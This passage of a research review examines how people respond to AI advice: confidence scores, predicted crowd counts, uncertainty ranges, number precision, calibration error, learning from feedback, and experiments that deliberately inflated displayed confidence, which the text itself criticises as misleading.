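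Some evidence also suggests that people give numbers less weight than reasons when they answer questions in words. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The effect of confidence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

Showing people alternative answers without probabilities has had mixed results in verbal tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. People got this help only on the questions where the model was least confident, which came from tests of knowledge, reading and the ability to spot deception. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, slightly above the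 model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and 5.3 points, not significantly different from zero, when it was wrong.

That result is better than most from single recommendations, because people did not get worse when the model was wrong. But not every study has found it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) evaluated a related method, Top-N assistance, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Compared with people working alone, the estimated effect was positive when the model was right and negative when it was wrong, as with ordinary advice.

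## Predicted counts and other numerical estimates

A predicted count can be the advice itself or optional support for it. When someone asks how many people are in a photograph, the advice is a count, such as "about 1,200," so the system can't give the advice without showing the number. When someone asks which of two photographs has the larger crowd, the advice is one of the photographs, and the system can show or leave out the counts (1,200 and 1,150, for example).

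Nearly all the experiments on numerical advice concern the first use. People move their own answers a good part of the way towards an estimate, even when it is badly wrong. Adding a range to the estimate has lowered reliance in some experiments and raised it in another. The second use has been little studied beyond the crowd comparisons of 2020, which showed the counts together with other information.

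### The confidence implied by two counts

To work out from two counts how likely the recommendation is to be right, readers need to know how large the counter's errors usually are. Under the same assumptions as in the first section (independent, bell-shaped errors), but with a standard deviation of 150 people per count, the calculation for 1,200 against 1,150 goes as follows:

1. The gap between the counts is 50.
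2. Both errors affect the gap, and their variances add up: 150² + 150² = 45,000. The square root of 45,000 is about 212, which is the standard deviation of the error in the gap.
3. The gap is therefore 50/212, or 0.24 standard deviations.
4. About 59% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.24 standard deviations above its centre, so the recommendation is right about 59% of the time.

As a formula, with Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve below x:

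P(recommendation is right) = Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. For 1,200 against 600, the gap is 2.83 standard deviations and the recommendation is right 99.8% of the time. The table also shows a more accurate counter.

| Gap between the counts | Error of 50 per count | Error of 150 per count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 59% |
| 150 | 98% | 76% |
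| 300 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Few laypeople would do this calculation in their heads, and the display leaves out the standard deviation they would need. The 59% also holds only if the errors in the two counts are independent. If both photographs come from the same camera and a pillar hides some of the crowd in each, the errors will be similar and will partly cancel out when one count is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the 59% rises to about 70%.

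The digits in a predicted count can make it look more accurate than it is. A density map might add up to 1,203.7, but the last few digits come from the addition and don't indicate how accurate the total is. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) warned that a single figure can make a forecast look much less uncertain than it is.

How well people can check a count depends on how many things there are to count. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), which tests AI models on counting objects in videos, no model gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time. Twenty people who watched a sample of 104 of the videos were exactly right 90.8% of the time, so they would have had good reason to overrule a model. Large crowds are harder to check. *A Study of Human Gaze Behavior During Visual Crowd Counting* (2020) tracked the eyes of ten people as they counted the people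 in 30 photographs. They counted small crowds person by person or group by group, but for large crowds they tended to count one section and extrapolate. They tended to undercount and were less accurate than the best algorithms of the time.

### Crowd estimates and the source of the advice

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports the largest experiments that used crowd counts as advice. About 1,500 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in three experiments. For each of ten photographs, participants estimated the number of people, saw a count as advice, and then gave a second estimate. The photographs showed between 15 and 5,000 people. Five were hard, and the five easy ones were each an enlarged quarter of a hard one.

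Everyone saw a count, and only its label varied. The count was described as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, it was the correct answer under both labels.

In the first experiment (530 people), each participant saw the same label throughout. The algorithm label raised the weight on advice by 0.108 on easy photographs and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. With a difference of 0.108, someone whose first estimate was 400 people away from the advice would move about 43 people further toward it. In the second experiment (514 people), participants saw both labels. The algorithm label made no significant difference on easy photographs (0.027), but it again had a small extra effect on hard ones (0.038). Difficulty mattered more than the label. In the first experiment, people gave 0.15 more weight to advice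 on hard photographs than on easy ones.

In the third experiment, half of the suggested counts were correct and half were twice the true number. People noticed some of the bad advice, since they gave the doubled counts less weight than the correct ones. The difference was 0.11 when the advice was labelled as coming from other people and slightly larger, at more than 0.14, when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

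However, this ability seems to have disappeared on the hard photographs. The regression includes a term of −0.146 for the combination of difficulty and advice quality. Under the coding that Bogert and colleagues describe, this term almost exactly cancels the extra weight that people gave to correct algorithmic counts on easy photographs. They don't draw this conclusion, but it is plausible. Most people can see that a photograph of 20 people doesn't show 40, whereas 4,000 is hard to rule out for a crowd of 2,000. If the conclusion is right, people were worst at spotting bad counts on the photographs where they generally relied on advice most.

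Giving a doubled count less weight doesn't prevent harm either, because the doubled count is usually further from the person's first estimate. Suppose a photograph shows 1,000 people and someone first guesses 700. A weight of 0.60 on the correct count moves their estimate to 880, while a weight of 0.46 on a count of 2,000 moves it to 1,298. The second shift is more than three times as large, and it leaves them about as far from the truth as their first guess.

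These experiments test the effect of a count's source. They can't show whether displaying counts to support a choice helps, because no participant chose between photographs or received advice without a number.

The weights are also hard to compare across papers. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55 when the researchers pooled all the rounds, but 0.41 when they averaged across participants. The pooled figure depends more on rounds where the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists only one study that measured weight on advice, so there are few other results to compare with.

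### Apartment prices and large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked a total of 3,800 laypeople in four experiments to estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

In the first experiment, 252 people worked without a model and about 1,000 saw a model's predicted price for each apartment. Some of the second group could also see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Before the test, everyone practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices.

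On ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than people who didn't, but less accurate than the model itself, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people could either follow an AI's house price or enter their own, and they also tended to be further off when they entered their own.

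The last two apartments were included to test how people handled bad predictions. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination was. People who saw the prediction corrected part of the error, so their estimates were closer to the real price than the model's, but further from it than the estimates of people who hadn't seen the prediction. The other apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was invented and had no real price, but people with the model again gave higher estimates than people without it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had similar results.

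People who could see the formula didn't follow the good predictions more closely than people who saw only the prediction, and they corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less. The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing half of the 800 participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning moved further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

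The anchoring result probably carries over to crowd counts. If anything, people should be more vulnerable there, since a wrong count for a dense crowd is harder to recognise than a wrong price for an apartment with too many bathrooms. The warning is also promising, but the researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice and told participants exactly what to look at. A crowd counter would need to detect difficult photographs itself, which is easy for blurred images but hard for sharp ones that it miscounts.

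In the third apartment experiment, people gave the same weight to predictions from a "Model" and from a "Human Expert", which seems to conflict with the crowd experiments. The two sets of results may both be right, because a property expert is a more credible alternative to a model than the average guess of 5,000 strangers. For crowd photographs, it isn't obvious who the human expert would be.

### Adding a range

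Showing how uncertain an estimate is should make people follow it less when it is unreliable. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, found that it could make them follow it more. In their experiment, 190 people estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's prediction, and revised their estimates. Some saw only the predicted rent. The others also saw a curve of possible rents around it, which for each person was always one of four kinds:

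- a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of $80;
- a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of $250;
- a lopsided curve;
- a curve with two peaks and very little probability at the predicted rent.

On average, people who saw a curve gave estimates $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw only the number (p = 0.004). Estimates were closest to the prediction when the curve was narrow, which makes sense. But they were also closer with a wide or two-peaked curve than with no curve, even though those shapes should have made people more cautious.

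The 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning revised their estimates most when the curve was narrow. The other 138, who are more like ordinary users, showed no clear response to its shape or width. They may have taken any curve as a sign of a careful model. They also had a reason to doubt the narrow curve. The researchers drew the curves by hand, and in one practice case the model was wrong by $510, more than six times the narrow curve's standard deviation.

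The $49 difference isn't conclusive. The five groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved from their first estimates, so some of the difference may come from those first estimates. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because the seven hypothetical apartments had no real rents.

More recent experiments point the other way. In the first of two experiments in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), 80 people estimated house prices and then saw an AI's price with a range in words and figures. A 3% range around $100,000 ran from $97,000 to $103,000. Each person saw a mixture of ranges, which went up to 90%. People gave less weight to the advice as the range widened (p < 0.001).

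The weight depended even more on whether the person's first estimate was already inside the range. The following weights are calculated from the published regression, assuming it codes a 90% range as 0.9. They apply to people who learned that the uncertainty was due to natural variation in the data.

| Range | First estimate outside the range | First estimate inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% either side | 0.87 | 0.30 |
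| 45% either side | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 90% either side | 0.57 | 0.33 |

People whose first estimate was outside the range gave wide ranges less weight. This was sensible, because the researchers had placed the middle of wider ranges further from the true price. People whose estimate was inside the range moved little, however wide it was. Being inside a 3% range is good support for an estimate, but a 90% range around $100,000 runs from $10,000 to $190,000 and includes almost any guess. Some people may still have taken such a wide range as confirmation of their estimate.

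The ranges probably worked better than the curves partly because participants could compare narrow ranges with wide ones, whereas each participant in the rent experiment saw only one kind of curve. Holstein and colleagues also used text instead of a graph, and let people continue only if they had correctly answered every question about what the uncertainty meant. Everyone in their experiment saw ranges, so it doesn't show whether a range is better than a number alone.

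In *More Than Confidence Scores*, by Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help, and one group received no uncertainty information. Stating the uncertainty significantly reduced reliance, and did so more when the stated cause was randomness in the data than when it was a gap in the model's knowledge. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar result from Leffrang and Müller (2021), who showed people forecasts of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. People were less willing to follow the forecast when the display made its uncertainty more prominent.

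Lower reliance is an improvement only if people become more selective, and neither result shows that they did. Older research on weather forecasts is more encouraging. In a 2006 game that McGrath and colleagues also describe, players used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads, and those who saw error bars could make more money. A range suits that decision well because the player has to judge whether the snowfall might pass a certain level.

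Comparing two crowds is harder because the reader has to combine two ranges. With a standard deviation of 150, the 95% ranges for counts of 1,200 and 1,150 are roughly 906 to 1,494 and 856 to 1,444. They overlap almost completely, and a reader who concludes that the call is close would be right. But the ranges for counts of 1,200 and 750 also overlap, from 906 to 1,044, even though the recommendation is right about 98% of the time. Anyone who treats overlap as "too close to call" would reject good advice. For this task, a designer could avoid the problem by displaying the 98% directly.

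### Exact and rounded numbers

Designers could also round the counts. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people's estimates stayed closer to a precise starting number than to a round one. If that applies to AI advice, a count of 1,203 would influence people's estimates more than "about 1,200" would, without good reason.

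The precision of a number may not affect people's estimates when the number comes from a computer program. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to guess what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price, precision made no difference. Zhang and Schwarz argue that the norms of conversation lead people to assume a human speaker has a reason for giving exact figures, but that people don't assume this of a program.

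This experiment was small, with about 28 people per group. Also, the retailer gave its own price, while the program gave an average over three shops, and averages often come out at odd amounts. The experiment was done before people were used to AI systems that answer in ordinary sentences, and someone who asks a chatbot for a count might well treat the reply as they would a person's.

For advice in general, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) found that more precise advice had somewhat more influence in a sample of 195 people. People who thought the advice was better followed it more, which fits the idea that they take precision as a sign of quality. The effect was not strong, and it is unclear whether exact digits from a crowd counter would matter.

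Rounding clearly helps when people use the counts to make a choice. Counts of 1,203 and 1,151 both become 1,200 when rounded to the nearest hundred, which shows readers that the system can barely distinguish the two crowds. But rounding does not protect people from large mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the model's predictions were rounded to the nearest $100,000 and still pulled people towards the wrong price.

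### The missing experiment on crowd comparisons

No known experiment has randomly assigned people to see or not see the two predicted counts while keeping everything else the same, and none has put ranges beside predicted crowd counts. The 2025 and 2026 tests of ranges used house prices and insurance costs.

Such an experiment would be simple to run. Everyone would see the same pairs of photographs with the same recommendations, and half of the participants would also see the counts. Some pairs would have a small gap, such as 1,200 against 1,150, and others a large one, such as 1,200 against 600. If people use the gap as a measure of confidence, seeing the counts should make them follow the recommendation more when the gap is large and less when it is small. If they are merely impressed by numbers, they should follow it more for both kinds of pair.

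As with low confidence scores, correctly interpreting a small gap between two crowds' predicted counts would improve accuracy only for people who can compare those crowds better than the system does. But people also find nearly equal crowds hard to tell apart.

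## Misleading confidence scores and learning from feedback

Many of the experiments so far gave people scores that roughly matched how often the model was right. Real models' scores often don't, and people seldom notice unless someone tells them or they see the right answers. If they see the right answer immediately after each case, most can learn within 50 cases to adjust for scores that are consistently too high or too low. Scores that researchers exaggerated on purpose have made people more accurate, but mainly in tasks where the advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it.

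### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort a model's recommendations into bins by confidence score, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. They then compare the average score in each bin with the share of its recommendations that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

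where n_m is the number of recommendations in bin m, n is the total number, acc_m is the share of the bin that is right, and conf_m is the bin's average score. An invented example with two bins:

| Bin | Recommendations | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Low scores | 40 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. This model is overconfident when its scores are high and slightly underconfident when they are low. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the two gaps don't cancel out, but a user can't tell from the result whether to adjust the scores up or down.

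Some models' confidence scores are too high and others' are too low, so people reading them shouldn't assume that AI is always overconfident. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, including one from the ResNet family, to which the classifier in the 2020 animal task belongs. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of a standard set of photographs, but its scores were too low, with an expected calibration error of 0.094. An older model was right on only 81.8% but was better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

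Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one number before applying the softmax function, and choose that number using labelled examples. In the leopard example from the first section, dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the leopard's probability from 62% to 49% and raises the jaguar's from 30% to 34%, so the recommendation is still "leopard". Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

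However, recalibration may not work for photographs unlike the labelled examples. Hekler and colleagues tested the classifiers on images with added blur, noise and other damage. For one model on the most severely damaged images, the calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

### Good calibration with useless scores

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Each invented model in the next table makes 100 recommendations, and 70 are right. Separation, as defined in the section on confidence scores, is the chance that a random right recommendation scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

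| Scores | Expected calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every recommendation | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 recommendations (45 right), 50% for the rest (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| 60% for every right one, 50% for every wrong one | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 60% for every right one, 90% for every wrong one | 0.55 | 0 |

The first model is calibrated, but its scores can't help people tell correct advice from wrong advice, like those of the model in the first section that always gives 50%. The third is badly calibrated, yet a person who learned what its two scores meant could catch every mistake. The last model gives higher scores to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. People who take its scores at face value will follow its errors and doubt its correct answers, although someone who learned to read the scores backwards could also catch every mistake.

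Li and Steyvers (2025) note that developers can often correct poor calibration after a model is trained, whereas improving separation typically requires changing the model or its training.

### Few people notice bad calibration

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how miscalibrated confidence scores affect people's decisions. In the first of two experiments, 126 people identified which of three American cities a photograph showed. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

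Everyone started with ten practice photographs, and in the first experiment they received no feedback on them. In the second, another 126 people learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and the researchers also told them whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Nobody in either experiment received feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

| Average score | Adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy | Recognised the problem |
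|---|---|---|---|
| **No feedback or warning** | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |
| **Practice feedback and warning** | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 45% | 7.0 points | 76% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 59% | 12.5 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 46% | 8.0 points | 74% |

Without feedback, people more or less accepted the scores as accurate. Scores that were too high significantly increased overreliance, and scores that were too low increased underreliance. Both reduced the benefit of the advice by about 5 points. People without AI help averaged 65% on these photographs, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. With calibrated scores, people seem to have been fairly good at choosing when to follow the AI.

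The feedback and warning helped people recognise the problem but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People with the overconfident AI went from adopting too much advice to adopting less than people with calibrated scores did. They also rated the AI's answers as less accurate, although their accuracy had not changed.

Participants couldn't learn how overconfident the AI was from the warning or from the ten practice photographs. The AI got seven of the ten right, when its average confidence score of 80% implied eight. Nobody could reliably spot overconfidence from one extra mistake, so most of the people who recognised it were probably repeating what the researchers had told them.

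### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people more practice and much clearer scores. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

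The animations were a cover story. All the colours had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was "right" in 50% of trials, which meant that always trusting it or never trusting it would give a result no better than chance. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score:

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
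|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The typical scores are converted from the paper's log-odds averages. An ideal observer who knew how the researchers generated the scores could have judged 97% of trials correctly.

By the last ten trials, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as people shown standard ones. Those shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They still accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had become more selective.

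Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. People began below chance because they trusted high scores, which in this group usually came with wrong answers. Li and Steyvers classed anyone who was right on 60% or less of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Non-learners made up 44% of the people with reversed scores, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a person who guesses has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60% on 20 trials.

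The "standard" scores were not calibrated in the usual sense. We calculate from the distributions in the paper that the AI was right about 96% of the time when it gave a score of 60%. The scores were standard only in that 50% was the right point to switch from distrust to trust. The experiment therefore compared different cutoffs and directions, and no group saw calibrated scores.

### How trust changes after one mistake

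Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of the learning. It assumes that people translate the stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

The number b is baseline trust. If b is above zero, people believe the AI is right more than half the time when it reports 50% confidence. The number w is sensitivity, or how much a person's belief changes when the score changes. With b = 0 and w = 1, people take scores at face value. If w is negative, they think the AI is less likely to be right as its score rises.

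Both numbers change after every trial, in proportion to how surprising the outcome was:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates α_b and α_w set how fast each number changes, and both depend on whether the AI was right.

A participant shown overconfident scores might start with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, close to the averages in the paper, and then see the AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. In this group, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity.

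1. The log-odds of 90% are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.
2. The log-odds of the perceived chance are 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.20, or 1.92. This converts to a chance of 87%.
3. The AI was wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.87, or −0.87.
4. Trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.87, or 0.20.
5. Sensitivity falls to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20, or 0.50.

After the AI's first answer turns out to be wrong, this participant's estimate of its chance of being right when it reports 90% confidence falls from 87% to about 79%. A right answer would have raised the estimate only to 91%, because a right answer at 90% confidence is hardly surprising.

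By trial 50, average trust in this group had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. Participants had first read a stated 50% as about 65%, but now read it as about 13%. They had learned to discount the scores in general and to pay more attention to the differences between them.

The model predicted 75% of individual judgements. It estimated that, with reversed scores, the learners' sensitivity fell to −2.15, while the non-learners' ended at 0.01. The non-learners apparently stopped treating high scores as a good sign but never began to treat them as a bad one.

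### Why everyday users may learn less

People probably learn more slowly outside a laboratory. Participants in this experiment had only one thing to learn, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones far more cleanly than most real models' scores probably do. Participants also couldn't solve the task themselves, so they couldn't check the AI's answers against their own, but they also didn't have to weigh its confidence against theirs.

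That comparison adds to what a person has to learn. Someone with four levels of confidence in their own answer, using an AI that can show 11 different scores, faces 44 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* proves that, in the hardest cases, the total loss while learning grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T)

where H is the number of human confidence levels, B the number of AI scores and T the number of decisions. With perfect human-alignment, the property described in the section on confidence scores, the person needs to learn only one cutoff for each level of their own confidence, so four in this example. A simple learning procedure can then keep the loss to roughly √(H × T × log T), however many scores the AI uses.

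Both the proof and Li and Steyvers's experiment assume that users always learn the right answer, but everyday users often don't. A person who uses an app to identify an animal may never find out what it was, and a lender who rejects an applicant won't learn whether that applicant would have repaid.

Even with feedback, people don't always report changing their minds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating didn't change.

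Some of this is probably rounding. If a person believes the AI is 70% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as ten observations, one more correct answer should raise it only to 73%, and one mistake should lower it to 64%. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by 3 points. But rounding is a less convincing explanation for people who never changed their ratings. At the end of a task, their ratings were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else.

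These ratings concern the AI's overall accuracy, whereas participants in the dot experiment learned to interpret individual scores, so the two findings don't conflict. In the speed-dating experiment, too, the accuracy people observed affected their decisions more than the model's confidence scores did. People may learn that a system is often wrong more readily than they learn that it is wrong when its score is below 75%.

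### Does better calibration change decisions?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found almost no sign that correcting a model's scores changes what people do, though it should if people take the scores at face value. In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the model's probability of repayment. Each participant judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome each time.

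Some groups saw the original probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. The correlation between each person's ratings and the model's predictions was about the same with both. This may be partly because the original probabilities weren't badly miscalibrated. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, so the typical change was only a few percentage points. By contrast, Li and colleagues changed their scores by 10 points and found clear effects.

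Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under risk treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula, with the setting they chose for Americans, predicts that a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The adjustment reverses this effect, so the screen shows roughly 90% for an event with a true probability of about 80%.

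People's ratings followed these adjusted probabilities significantly more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments. Ratings of trust in the model did not differ significantly between the original, calibrated and adjusted versions.

A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions, and the paper doesn't report whether people cancelled the right outings or approved the right loans. The adjustment also pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%. If the researchers calculated the correlations with the displayed numbers, this wider spread could raise the correlations even if people responded to each percentage as before. The correlation was lower in a control group that saw similar probabilities paired with random outcomes. But those participants could see that the forecasts were worthless, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the spread.

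### Exaggerating scores on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) went further and looked for the scores that would make people most accurate, whether or not those scores were true. They first collected thousands of responses to advice and trained a small neural network to predict how people would react to a given score. They then used it to choose the two settings, α and β, in this formula:

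log-odds of displayed score = α × (log-odds of true score) + β

This form applies to the recommended answer, whose true score is at least 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a true 60% becomes 80% and a true 90% becomes 96%. The recommendation never changes. The best settings had a large β, so even the least certain advice appeared with a fairly high confidence score.

The researchers tested the result on four tasks with two possible answers each. About half of the 50 people in each task saw unexaggerated confidence scores, and the rest saw exaggerated ones. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. Nobody received feedback on individual questions.

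Accuracy rose more with exaggerated scores in nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where exaggeration added 8.5 points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The combined American and British results were statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The gains were larger where the advice was much better than the people:

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | Gain from copying all the advice |
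|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26.4 points |
| Recognising cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 16.8 points |
| Guessing incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8.0 points |
| Detecting sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5.4 points |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. For paintings, almost anything that made people follow more advice would have helped. In a further test with 100 people, those who saw honest confidence scores reached 79.2% and those who saw exaggerated ones reached 82.7%. Both groups would have done better by copying every AI answer.

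That test also included a group that saw the same high score beside every recommendation. After adjusting for people's first answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 29.1 points with the constant score, 28.5 with the exaggerated scores and 19.0 with honest ones. A constant score can't help anyone tell good advice from bad, so much of the benefit probably came from people following more of the advice, both good and bad.

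This helps explain why overconfidence did harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, which also used city photographs. Their AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so copying all the advice would have gained only about 5 points. People who saw calibrated scores gained 12 points by following the advice selectively. Exaggerating an AI's confidence helps when people underuse an adviser much better than they are, so a designer who doesn't know how accurate users are on their own can't tell whether it will help.

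The more basic objection is that the scores are false. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead people, and they say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. Someone shown 80% when the true figure is 60% may skip a check they would otherwise have made. Li and colleagues also warn that a company with an interest in the outcome could adjust scores to steer users towards choices that harm them.

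The benefit might not last either. None of the participants could see how often the confident advice was wrong, whereas people in the 2026 dot experiment learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials. If users of a real system did the same, its designers would have to inflate the scores further to keep the benefit, and users would also discount any uninflated score it gave later.

Telling people that the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, and people alone only 64%, would have been a truthful way to encourage them to follow more of it. The researchers told participants in the first round of data collection that the advice was about 80% accurate, but no experiment compared exaggerated scores with a plain statement of both accuracies.

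## Numerical skill and the way the number is presented

A number can persuade people without informing them. Some can't interpret it and take their confusion as a sign that the system is intelligent. Others are used to working with numbers and assume this one is meaningful. Researchers have tried to make the numbers clearer, for example by restating percentages as frequencies ("correct 5 out of 10 times") or adding a written reason for the model's uncertainty. In two experiments, people responded more sensibly to frequencies than to percentages. But none of the formats below clearly helped people reject wrong advice.

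### Robots with unexplained numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found both reactions in a study of three imaginary rescue robots. They recruited 96 American undergraduates who were taking an AI course and 83 people from Mechanical Turk who knew nothing about programming or AI. All of them were 25 or younger. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and needed a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others. Only the commentary differed:

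- one robot gave a reason for each move;
- one announced the move ("I will move right");
- one displayed a set of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, learned estimates of how much reward each possible move will lead to. The robot's software picks the move with the highest value. Participants didn't know this, or which number belonged to which move. Even with labels, the Q-values would show which move scored best but not why.

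Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed. The robot that gave reasons came first overall. The table compares the other two.

| Quality | AI students preferred | People without an AI background preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | numbers | neither |
| Understandability | announcements | announcements |
| Confidence in its ability | neither | announcements |
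| Willingness to give it a second chance | neither | announcements |
| Friendliness | announcements | announcements |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought the robot that gave them was more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers came from a formula and that they could use it to find faults later. Some people without an AI background took their confusion as evidence of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

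Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. For the group without an AI background, this conclusion relies more on comments like that one than on the rankings. This group ranked the robot with numbers below the robot with announcements on four of the five qualities, including confidence in its ability to do the job. Unexplained numbers seem to have put off more laypeople than they impressed.

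The study also measured only perceptions. Participants never had to accept or reject advice, so the study can't show whether the numbers would have led them to follow more incorrect advice. Participants also had to rank robots that behaved identically, which may have made weak impressions look like firm preferences.

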